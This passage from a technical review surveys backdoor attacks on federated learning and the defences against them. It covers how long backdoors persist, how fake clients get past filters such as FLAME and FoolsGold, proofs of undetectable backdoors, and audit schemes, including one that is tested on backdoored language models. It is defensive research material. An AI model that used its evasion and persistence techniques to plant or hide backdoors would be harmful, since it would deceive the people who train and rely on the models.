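The reported improvement was generally about twofold across ten language and image tasks. The attacker needed at least 40 turns to implant the backdoor. If devices were selected at random, an attacker controlling 1% of them would get a turn about every ten rounds, so 40 turns would take around 400 rounds.

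The later paper *BackFed* notes that *Neurotoxin* used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor, which could make the results look better than they would on new inputs. Lian and colleagues found that their own adaptation of the method did no better than an ordinary single attacker, though they say the tuned original might have done better.

### Backdoors that last for hundreds of rounds

Researchers have since reported much longer lifespans. In *SPA* (2025), by Zhu, Li and colleagues, one malicious client took part for a limited number of rounds, and the backdoor still worked after 1,000 rounds without it. They report that conventional backdoors typically decay within 100 to 200 rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients left after round 400, and the backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 rounds while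 Neurotoxin's gradually weakened.

Lian and colleagues measure a backdoor's persistence only over the rounds after the last malicious update, since an attacker who is still present can keep renewing it. Twelve of the 19 studies they reviewed reported no such period. Among those that did, an attack called FCBA still had success rates of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on road signs after 120 honest rounds. *DOPA* (2025) reports that one malicious client's backdoor kept a success rate close to 100% through 2,000 rounds under some defences, but by the same standard, only the rounds after that client's last update count towards persistence.

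The choice of threshold can change how long a backdoor appears to last even more. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoor accuracy was at least 50% in one to ten of the rounds after the attack, depending on the configuration. For the same backdoors, it was at least 25% in 272 to 387 rounds.

These lifespans affect how many clients an attacker needs. If the server picks ten clients per round and 0.01% are malicious, it picks a malicious one about once every 1,000 rounds. A backdoor that lasts 11 or 67 rounds would be absent most of the time, and users would be exposed only if the project released the model soon after an attack. A backdoor that lasts 1,000 rounds could survive until the next attack, if one round was enough to implant it.

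### Which attackers had no task data

The evidence on attackers without task data and the evidence on persistent backdoors come from different experiments.

| Study | Attacker's data | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Data on the compromised devices | Lower accuracy |
| Cao and Gong | None | Lower accuracy |
| Mozaffari and colleagues, fake clients | None | Lower accuracy |
| Mozaffari and colleagues, mixed attack | A few clients' data, and images generated from it | Lower accuracy |
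| *SoK* | Task data | Backdoor |
| Lai and colleagues | Pooled data of the compromised clients | Backdoor |
| Zhang and colleagues | Task data | Backdoor |
| *SPA* | Task data | Backdoor |

*DarkFed* implanted backdoors with fake clients, but the lowest share it tested was 5%, far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for compromised devices. No published experiment appears to measure how long a backdoor lasts after clients without task data implant it and leave. It could fade faster than one trained on real examples, because an attacker who has never seen the honest clients' data can't check which weights their training will keep changing. It could also last longer if ordinary data never activates it, as Cao and colleagues proved for a finished model.

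## Which checks on updates and finished models find these backdoors?

Honest training may not remove a backdoor, so a project needs to block malicious updates before averaging them or repair the model afterwards. Every check relies on an assumption about what distinguishes a backdoor. The malicious update may be unusually large, point in an unusual direction or closely resemble other malicious updates, or the resulting model may behave oddly on test data. Researchers designed most of these checks against attackers who had real examples of the task. An attacker without them may be easier to catch, since training on road signs or noise produces unusual updates, but several of the assumptions don't depend on the attacker's data.

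### Limiting how far one client can move the model

In 2019, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues proposed two simple measures in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. The main one is norm clipping. The server computes the size, or norm, of each update $\Delta_k$ by squaring its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. If the size exceeds a limit $S$, the server shrinks the whole update to that limit:

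$$\bar{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

An update that changes two weights by 3 and 4 has a size of 5. A size limit of 1 scales the changes down to 0.6 and 0.8, which keeps the update's direction and cuts its size to a fifth.

Suppose the server averages $m$ updates equally and $c$ of them come from malicious clients, the set $M$. Each clipped update has a size of at most $S$, and their sizes add up fully only if they all point the same way, so

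$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in M} \bar{\Delta}_k \right\rVert \le \frac{cS}{m}$$

In the earlier example of model replacement, no honest client moved the weight by more than 0.04, and one attacker among ten clients submitted a change of +4.00 to raise it from 0.50 to 0.90. If the server limits each client's change to 0.05, it cuts the attacker's 4.00 to 0.05, which moves the average by only 0.005. Scaling no longer helps the attacker, because the unscaled change of +0.40 would also be cut to 0.05. The attacker could still reach 0.90 after 80 rounds, but only if it took part in every round and the honest clients never pulled the weight back.

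This bound holds whatever data the attacker has, but it limits only how far the model can move, and a small move may be enough to implant a backdoor. Fake clients also raise $c$. DarkFed's fake clients sent updates close in size to honest ones, and clipping did nothing to stop them.

The second measure adds a little Gaussian noise to the model after clipping, to weaken whatever remains of the backdoor. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues call the combination "weak" differential privacy, because a real privacy guarantee would need much more noise. They found that it mitigated backdoors in a model that recognizes handwritten characters without hurting overall performance.

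Later tests of clipping with noise were less favourable. In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it cut the success rate of model replacement on CIFAR-10 from 65.21% to 19.11%. It cut the success rate of a rare-input attack from 63.65% to 15.75%, but clean accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. In *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) had 10% of clients poison their data whenever the server selected them. Clipping with noise lowered the success rate only from 92.80% to 84.21%, and accuracy dropped by almost 14 points. Both teams were promoting a rival defence and may not have looked for the best amount of noise.

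### Rejecting updates that stand out

A malicious update can be as small as an honest one and still point in a different direction. Servers usually compare directions by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two in opposite directions. Suppose one honest client changes two weights by 3 and 1, another changes them by 2 and 2, and a malicious client changes them by −1 and 3. The first honest update and the malicious one are the same size, so clipping affects both equally. But the two honest updates have a similarity of 0.89, while the malicious update has a similarity of 0 to the first and 0.45 to the second.

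FLAME groups clients by how similar their updates are and keeps a group that contains more than half of them. It then clips the remaining updates to the median size and adds noise. RFLBAT uses principal component analysis to reduce each update to a few numbers that capture most of the variation between clients, then looks for clusters. Both methods assume that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones.

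Attackers without task data should find it harder to make their updates look honest, but DarkFed's fake clients imitated honest updates and got past both FLAME and RFLBAT. These filters may therefore catch a data-free attacker only if it doesn't try to disguise its updates.

Honest clients may also differ too much from one another for checks to pick out the malicious ones. Yang and colleagues varied how unevenly the classes were spread across 100 clients, ten of which were malicious and had their own data. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

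| Defence | Similar client data | Slightly uneven | More uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.73% | 88.92% | 92.80% | 97.04% |
| FLAME | 10.85% | 87.17% | 93.78% | 98.86% |
| Multi-Krum | 21.59% | 72.77% | 78.07% | 97.85% |
| Krum | 2.76% | 3.26% | 7.22% | 3.74% |

Krum kept the backdoor out, but it adopts only one client's model per round, and its clean accuracy was 39.08% with very uneven data. FLAME's failure is harder to interpret because it stopped ordinary poisoning under similar conditions in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. Its performance evidently depends on details of the set-up that differ between the papers.

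FAROS, the defence by Hu and colleagues, exaggerates the differences between updates before comparing them. It rescales each update and raises the size of every entry to a power $\varphi$, keeping the sign. With a power of 2, entries of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, so the larger one is now 16 times the smaller instead of four times. A backdoor that depends on a few large entries then stands out more. An earlier defence called Scope uses a fixed power, whereas FAROS chooses one each round:

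$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD_t}$$

$D_t$ measures how inconsistent the updates' directions are in round $t$, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest power allowed, and $k$ sets how quickly the power falls as $D_t$ rises. When the updates are similar, FAROS strongly exaggerates small differences between them. When they are already scattered, it hardly changes the differences, to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data. The server then picks a core of clients most similar to everyone else, averages their updates, and keeps only the clients closest to that average.

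The tests used 200 clients, with 20 selected per round. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 65.21% | 2.87% | 1.62% | 0.52% |
| Backdoored model kept close to the global one | 13.88% | 26.76% | 4.56% | 3.43% |
| Rare inputs, model also kept close | 63.65% | 56.71% | 5.12% | 2.67% |

FAROS kept clean accuracy within 2.3 percentage points of plain averaging. The paper's text differs from its table on several figures. For FAROS against rare inputs, the text gives 4.67% and the table gives 2.67%. If the text is correct, the lead over Scope would fall to less than half a percentage point. The attackers had their own data. FAROS also assumes that most clients in every round are honest, which an attacker with many fake clients could prevent.

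### Clients that are too alike

FoolsGold makes nearly the opposite assumption, that honest clients have different data while one attacker's clients all push towards the same goal. It therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates are very similar to each other's over time. It doesn't need an honest majority, but like FedGraph, it may miss a lone attacker. It may also penalise honest clients with similar data.

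DarkFed's fake clients got past FoolsGold, although fake clients seem easy for it to detect because one attacker usually computes all their updates from the same material. Huang and colleagues also consider defences of this kind easy to circumvent, even though in their data-free attack a single party does all the computation and may submit the same update through every client.

DeepSight infers characteristics of a client's training data from its update. The server feeds random inputs to each client's model and compares the outputs with those of the global model. It also examines the changes in the last layer. From these it estimates how varied the client's labels were, since training a backdoor puts unusual emphasis on one label. It then groups clients that seem to have similar data and rejects groups in which most members look suspicious.

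This assumption could still hold when the attacker has no task data, because a DarkFed client still has to teach the model to give the same answer for every triggered image. Li and colleagues didn't test DeepSight, so it isn't clear whether it would detect this emphasis on one answer.

### Testing the model on real data

Andreina, Marson and colleagues introduced the defence BaFFLe in 2020. It judges the global model using honest clients' real data, which a fake client lacks. After each round, the server sends the new model to several clients, who test it on their private data and compare its mistakes in each class with those of earlier models. If enough of them vote against the new model, the server discards it and keeps the old one.

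Suppose a client has 50 pictures of dogs, and recent models got about four of them wrong. The client would vote against a new model that got twelve wrong. But a backdoor that responds only to an artificial patch might leave the count at four, because no honest client's pictures contain the patch. BaFFLe is better suited to detecting backdoors that affect inputs some honest clients have, or that reduce accuracy. An attacker without task data is more likely to reduce accuracy, but DarkFed lowered the CIFAR models' accuracy by less than one point, which honest clients might not notice.

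Huang and colleagues designed a data-free attack, DFA, and a defence specifically against data-free attackers. In both versions of DFA, fake clients generate training images from the current global model. One version makes images that the model can't assign to any class. The other picks a class at random, makes images that the model doesn't assign to that class, and labels them as that class. Training on either kind damages the global model. On CIFAR-10, the attack got past every defence tested at least half the time, and it often cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

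The REFD defence requires the server to have a reference dataset. The server runs every client's model on this dataset and checks whether the model favours one class or makes predictions with unusually low confidence, the typical effects of the two versions of DFA. It combines both checks into a score, which it uses to filter out suspicious updates. Accuracy then came close to its level without an attack.

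The paper is about attacks that lower accuracy, so these results aren't evidence that REFD can find backdoors. There is also reason to doubt that it can, because a backdoored model that works as intended is confident and unbiased on clean reference images and favours the target class only when the trigger is present.

REFD also needs data that may be hard to get. Huang and colleagues motivate their attack with tasks such as classifying a rare disease, for which an attacker is unlikely to have examples. The server might not have any either.

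### A guarantee for small changes

CRFL, which Xie, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, offers a mathematical guarantee instead of trying to identify attackers. In every round, the server clips the weights of the global model and adds Gaussian noise. To classify an input $x$, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model and chooses the most common answer:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_y\ \Pr_{\varepsilon}\left[f_{w+\varepsilon}(x) = y\right]$$

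Here $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\varepsilon$ for the noise. If 90% of the noisy copies answer "cat", a slight shift in $w$ can't change the majority. The proof bounds how far the attackers could have shifted the weights, based on the number of attackers, how many examples they poison, how much they alter each one and how strongly they scale their updates. If this bound is small enough, the model provably gives the same answer as it would have without the poisoning.

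This guarantee compares a poisoned dataset with the clean one the same client would otherwise have used. A fake client has no clean dataset, and a client that edits weights directly has no poisoned examples to measure, so the proof doesn't directly apply to either. The noise could still weaken their backdoors, but enough noise to stop an attack can reduce accuracy too much, as it did in Fang and Chen's experiments.

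### Rebuilding the trigger

Some defences try to work out the trigger. They don't rely on malicious updates looking unusual, so an attacker who imitates honest clients may still be caught.

The method by Yang and colleagues looks for backdoors on the server without any data. The server first averages all the updates into a provisional global model and compares it with the previous one. A generator then produces one image per class that is ambiguous to the old model but that the new one classifies confidently. These images show what the model has just learned, including any trigger. The server then searches them for patterns that, when added to the other generated images, make the new model assign all of them to one class. Triggers have this effect, which is rare for ordinary features. Finally, the server tests each client's model on the recovered patterns, drops the clients whose models respond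 with high confidence, and averages the remaining updates again.

| Dataset | Success with no defence | Success with trigger recovery | Rate in a model never attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.83% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 2.48% | 2.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.52% | 0.65% | 0.50% |
| Road signs | 99.60% | 0.14% | 0.20% |

Clean accuracy was about the same as without an attack. On MNIST, the defence kept the attack's success rate to 0.85% even when 80% of the clients were malicious, although accuracy fell by 4.56 points because so few clients were left to learn from. The filtering step was essential when clients had different data. With road sign data split most unevenly between clients, the attack's success rate was 89.69% without filtering and 0.48% with the full method.

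The method doesn't depend on what the attacker trained on, so it would be worth testing against DarkFed, but all the attackers in these experiments had task data. It also assumes that the previous global model is clean, so if a backdoor gets through once, later updates that reinforce it may no longer show up as new. The search could also miss a handcrafted path like the one in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, for the same reason Neural Cleanse did.

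In a peer-to-peer network, neighbours can search for the trigger together. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, the detector for image models that preceded Chorus. Each participant uses a few of its own images to look for a small patch that makes a neighbour's model give one fixed answer. Differences in data cause many false alarms, but these look random and differ between participants, while a real trigger produces much the same patch for everyone. A participant that finds a suspicious patch therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found, and rejects the update only if enough of them recovered a similar pattern.

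The test of ARGUS used 16 participants, each with three neighbours. Two were attackers, who tried to shield each other and frame honest participants. The ideal defence in the table is given the attackers' identities.

| Dataset | No defence | Clipping | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Accuracy with ARGUS | Accuracy with ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 78.0% | 29.3% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
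| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 72.4% | 24.9% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 99.8% | 57.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

Consulting neighbours mattered most for accuracy. Participants who acted only on their own suspicions also stopped the backdoor, but when the data was very uneven they rejected 82% of all updates, compared with 14% when they consulted neighbours. Multi-Krum did well on two of the datasets. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to the attackers not mixing in other participants' updates, which made their models drift away from the rest and become easy to spot.

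ARGUS needs several honest neighbours around every participant, and it looks only for compact patches. It can't find semantic backdoors, such as one triggered by green cars. It may also have trouble with large triggers. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, substitute data worked best with large triggers, and Neural Cleanse missed them.

### What still works under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, which rules out any check that needs to see them one by one.

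| Defence | What the defender must examine | Possible when the server sees only the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | The size of each update | No |
| Krum, FLAME, RFLBAT, FAROS | Differences between updates | No |
| FoolsGold, DeepSight | Each client's update or model | No |
| REFD | Each client's model | No |
| Trigger recovery by Yang and colleagues | Two global models, then each client's model | Only as far as recovering the trigger |
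| BaFFLe | The global model | Yes |
| CRFL | The global model | Yes |

Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client would skip that step unless it had to prove it had clipped. With trigger recovery, the server could still discover that a round had introduced a backdoor and discard the whole round, though it wouldn't know which client to exclude. More elaborate cryptography can get around some of these limits. FLAME, for example, describes a version in which two servers that don't collude compare encrypted updates. ARGUS has a similar limit in peer networks, since participants must see their neighbours' unmasked models.

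### Repairing the model after training

A defense that runs after training ends is also compatible with secure aggregation. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) builds on the observation that backdoors often use neurons that barely activate on clean inputs. The server runs a small clean dataset through the finished model and finds the least active inputs to one of its later layers. It then reverses the changes that training made to the weights attached to those inputs.

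Suppose a weight started at 0.10 and training raised it to 0.70. Pruning would set it to zero. FLAIN instead subtracts the change of 0.60 from the starting value, which gives −0.50. If the weight had been raising the score of the attacker's class when the trigger was present, it now lowers that score. The server does this to more and more weights until accuracy on the clean dataset falls by more than an acceptable amount.

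In the main tests, four of ten clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and a split trigger, FLAIN reduced attack success rates from 92–97% to 1.7–1.9%, while ordinary pruning left them at 79–92%. FLAIN lowered clean accuracy by up to five percentage points. It needed only 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the simpler datasets, and it still worked on CIFAR-10 when half the clients were malicious.

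These attackers also had task data. FLAIN's assumption seems to hold for a handcrafted path that stays inactive on ordinary images, but perhaps not for the version that Cao and colleagues adapted to survive pruning. FLAIN also requires the server to have some task data, and Ding and colleagues leave a version without this requirement to future work.

### Why detection needs assumptions

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can detect backdoors in training data without assuming something about that data. If dermatologists often place a ruler next to suspicious moles, a classifier trained on their pictures may learn to associate rulers with cancer. An attacker could create the same association by adding rulers to the pictures. In both cases the ruler predicts the label, and nothing in the data shows whether an attacker put it there. The paper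 therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset and builds a detector on that assumption.

A hospital whose training images always include a ruler may send an update much like an attacker's, and in federated learning the server can't look at the images to tell the two apart.

Inspecting the finished model also has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two separate results, each based on a standard assumption in cryptography or complexity theory.

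An attacker can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier, even without the training data. If a defender can only query the model and lacks the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, and it doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights and might see what was added.

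The other result covers defenders who see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, not the deep networks used in federated experiments. Both kinds compute random features of the input and train on those features. The attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of model, the proof relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, a network with a single hidden layer, it relies on the difficulty of the sparse PCA problem.

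Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They define undetectability through a guessing game. A detector receives either a clean or a backdoored model, with equal probability, and guesses which it is. Its advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\right|$$

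which is 0 for a detector that is right half the time and 1 for a perfect detector. They prove that, as the network's layers grow wider, the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero, if sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe. Sparse PCA asks whether a set of random vectors came from

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\ I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0,\ I + \theta vv^{\top})$$

The left-hand distribution is pure noise. The right-hand one has slightly more variation, of strength $\theta$, along a hidden direction $v$ with only a few nonzero entries. No known efficient algorithm can tell them apart when $\theta$ is small enough. An efficient algorithm that did so would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to detect a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

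In the tests, three detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly 56% of the time. The attack's success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6% across nine combinations of dataset and network. Clean accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points, which a defender who knew the expected accuracy might notice.

The theorem also compares the backdoored model with a clean model with added random noise, rather than a freshly trained one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noise hardly changes the model's answers, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. But a federated server could refuse updates that look like unexplained noise, whether or not they hide a backdoor. The theorem's attacker also controls the whole finished model and uses clean task images to design the trigger, so the result doesn't show that a client without data could implant such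 a backdoor through averaging.

One proof that favours the defender also doesn't cover attacks made without task data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels of poisoned examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach the model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover that rule. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, since the model must also learn it from the labels. The defender does need examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. The proof also requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It doesn't cover direct weight edits or training on road signs to attack a model of everyday objects.

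### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even a backdoor that has been proved undetectable may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removal to handwashing, which gets rid of germs whether or not anyone can see them.

One illustration is a program that adds numbers and wraps around at 100, but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute 37 + 48, the user picks a random number, such as 25, and asks the program for 37 + 25 and 48 − 25. It returns 62 and 23, and the user asks for their sum, which is 85. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. The program may be wrong about 37 + 48, but the user never asks for that sum directly. As long as errors are rare overall, most repetitions give the correct answer.

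The trick works because addition has a known structure. The proofs for machine learning similarly require the true labels to follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. They need no assumptions about the suspect model. But nobody knows of a comparable pattern for recognising photographs, so this isn't yet a practical defence for most models in federated experiments.

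Fine-tuning a model on clean data is practical but doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues trained their backdoored models for 20 more passes on a clean dataset about 1% as large as the training set. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% in a ResNet-18 that reads house numbers, but stayed above 99% in two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoors provably survive such training. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

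Preventing a backdoor doesn't require recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), like Hong and colleagues, suggest that whoever trains a model could prove that they followed the agreed procedure. The attacker described by Goldwasser and colleagues tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those too.

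## Can a project verify that updates were computed honestly?

A project can check who sent an update and, as Hong and colleagues suggested, whether it came from the agreed computation, instead of searching it for signs of a backdoor. A verifier needs to know only what honest training would have produced, not what a backdoor looks like.

Suppose a client receives a weight of 0.50, and one step of the agreed training on its pictures should lower it to 0.48. If the client submits 0.90, a verifier who repeats the step gets 0.48 and rejects the update, whether the 0.90 came from scaling, a handcrafted edit or a bug. But if the client mislabels some of its pictures before training, and a correct step on them gives 0.53, the verifier also gets 0.53 and accepts the update, because repeating the step doesn't restrict what data the client chooses.

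Being held to ordinary training may hurt an attacker without task data more than other attackers. DarkFed's fake clients copied the current model's scores and made their updates resemble honest ones, and neither step is part of ordinary training on labelled examples. If verification forced them to train normally on road signs, they would probably damage the model, as ordinary poisoning with unrelated pictures did in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Nobody appears to have tested DarkFed against a verifier.

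| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the computation | The update matches the agreed training on the declared data | Doing at least part of the training again | The verifier needs the data, unless it computes on disguised pieces of it |
| Cryptographic proof | The same, without a second run | Far more computation than the training itself | The data stays hidden |
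| Trusted hardware | The expected program ran on the device | Suitable chips and a longer running time | The data stays on the device |
| Enrolment check | Who the participant is | Administration, or a real device for every client | The participant gives up anonymity |

### Repeating the computation

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) has an auditor repeat single training steps of a language model. The trainer declares the batch of examples, the settings and the random seeds. The auditor starts from the same weights, recomputes only the last layers and rejects the step if its result differs from the trainer's by more than the normal variation between runs.

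They tested this on four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer poisoned part of a batch but declared a clean one. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of triggered requests. They also refused 15% to 46% of ordinary requests, so the backdoors were not subtle. For three of the models, the auditor could detect the deception from the output layer alone once 10% of the batch was poisoned. For Llama 3.2, that check worked only at 50%, and the auditor had to recompute more layers to catch smaller amounts. Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it, but the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method doesn't suit LoRA adapters.

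*Verde* (2025) has several trainers run the same program. If their results disagree, a protocol narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, so a referee has to recompute very little. This approach requires at least two full runs. Because different hardware can round numbers differently, the system includes operations that give identical results on every machine.

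Both methods require someone else to have the training data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead repeats the training using secure multi-party computation, in which several machines hold random-looking pieces of the data and calculate on them together, so that no machine has the original data.

The client publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its data, then one of each update. The project randomly chooses which updates to audit only after these fingerprints are published, so the client can't prepare an honest version just for the audit. A committee repeats the selected steps. Its results differ slightly from the client's because it uses different arithmetic, so Su and colleagues measured the normal differences over 100 honest steps and used them to set the tolerance.

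They tested the method on a small image classifier and two language models, the larger with 0.6 billion parameters. Attackers reused old updates, reversed their signs, multiplied them by five or ten, or computed them with false labels. The audits caught every attack and rejected no honest update. The audits also stopped an attacker who knew the tolerance and searched for a harmful update within it. The same kind of attacker succeeded up to 99.5% of the time against a rule that only limited the size of each entry.

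In these tests, the committee audited every update. That would be slow in practice, so Su and colleagues propose auditing a small share. If the project audits each update with probability $a$, its chance of catching a client that submits $n$ false updates at least once is

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

The table combines this calculation with their estimated running times for 5,000 updates to a tiny network of about 62,000 weights.

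| Share of updates audited | Time | Chance of catching 1 false update | 40 false updates | 100 false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,920 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 192 seconds | 10% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 96 seconds | 5% | 87.1% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 19 seconds | 1% | 33.1% | 63.4% |

Clients pay a deposit and lose it if they fail an audit. Su and colleagues calculate how large the deposit must be to deter someone who skips work to save money, but they acknowledge that other attackers may have more to gain. Model replacement can succeed with one scaled update, which an audit of 1% of updates would miss 99 times out of 100.

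Su and colleagues say their method cannot prevent data poisoning. Their audits caught false labels only because the client had already committed to the correct ones. A client that committed to false labels from the start would pass them.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but proving a whole training run takes a lot of computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a medium-sized image classifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only changes to small adapters. It reports proving times of 17 seconds per step for rank-8 adapters and 31 seconds for rank-16 adapters. At rank 8, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, though a laptop could check the final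 proof in under 0.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a finished model's score instead of its training. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test text, and the trainer proves how well those weights do on it. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model. But it doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights. A model with a well-made backdoor would still get a valid proof of a good score, unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

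Proofs can also guard against a malicious server. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have the server prove that it compared the clients' updates, excluded the outliers and averaged the rest by the published rule. A server that inserted a subnetwork into the average, as in *DABS*, couldn't produce a valid proof for the altered model. Their proofs took minutes at the scale they studied. The server still sees every update. The clients prove nothing about their own training, so a poisoned update that gets past the filter still enters the average, and the server's proof is still valid.

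### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software on the device can't read or alter. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the environment can issue a report with a fingerprint of the code it ran, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. A remote server can check the signature and learn which program produced a result.

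In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such an area to record how a client's training program runs and what it does with the data, weights and gradients. The server discards an update if the record doesn't match normal training. They simulated attackers who redirected the program to a malicious optimiser or replaced its finished update. The backdoor's success rate was 0% in all eight tests, but reached 49.5% under FLTrust and almost 100% under Krum. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, recording made training 9% to 20% slower.

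These attackers had broken into the device's software. Zhang and colleagues don't defend against physical attacks, such as feeding a sensor false input. Their recorder protects the data once the program has loaded it, but it wouldn't detect a picture that someone had mislabelled earlier.

Training large models requires graphics cards, but the most widely available protected areas are in ordinary processors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore runs the heavy calculation on an untrusted graphics card and has the protected area recompute a random sample of it.

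The signatures are only as reliable as the chip that holds the key. In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that extracted such keys from server processors. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the first, WireTap, took less than 45 minutes with equipment costing under $1,000, and let the attacker forge reports from Intel chips. The second, TEE.fail, also works on newer Intel and AMD chips. SecurityWeek reported that it can extract keys that let someone run AI workloads on Nvidia hardware while falsely claiming that they are protected. TEE.fail needs physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre, but a volunteer who owns the computer already has it. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes.

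### Checking who may join

An enrolment check keeps out fake clients and also makes the other checks more effective. A penalty for failing an audit has little effect if the client can return the next day under a new name, so deposits and trust scores work better when identities are hard to replace.

### How far honest steps and occasional checks can go

Honest training can gradually remove a backdoor, so a project might not need to check every step. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how honest training and checking combine to protect a model. In the paper's setting, the model's owner picks one trainer at random for each training step. The trainer is malicious with probability $p$ and honest with probability $q = 1-p$. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to implant the backdoor, which then survives up to $\pi$ honest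 steps in a row.

They describe this as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Before the backdoor works, the state is the number of the $\tau$ steps the attacker has completed. Afterwards, it is the number of honest steps since the last malicious one.

Real training falls somewhere between two extremes. In the attacker's best case, honest steps undo none of its progress. Each malicious step then takes $1/p$ steps to arrive on average, and the expected time to implant the backdoor is

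$$\mu_I = \frac{\tau}{p}$$

In the worst case for the attacker, one honest step erases everything, so it needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row:

$$\mu_I = \frac{1-p^{\tau}}{q\,p^{\tau}}$$

Suppose a fifth of selections are malicious and the attacker needs five steps, so $p = 0.2$ and $\tau = 5$. The first formula gives 5 / 0.2 = 25 steps. In the second, $p^\tau$ is 0.00032, so the result is 0.99968 / (0.8 × 0.00032) = 3,905 steps. The expected wait for five in a row can also be calculated as $1/p + 1/p^2 + \dots + 1/p^5$, or 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125, which gives the same total.

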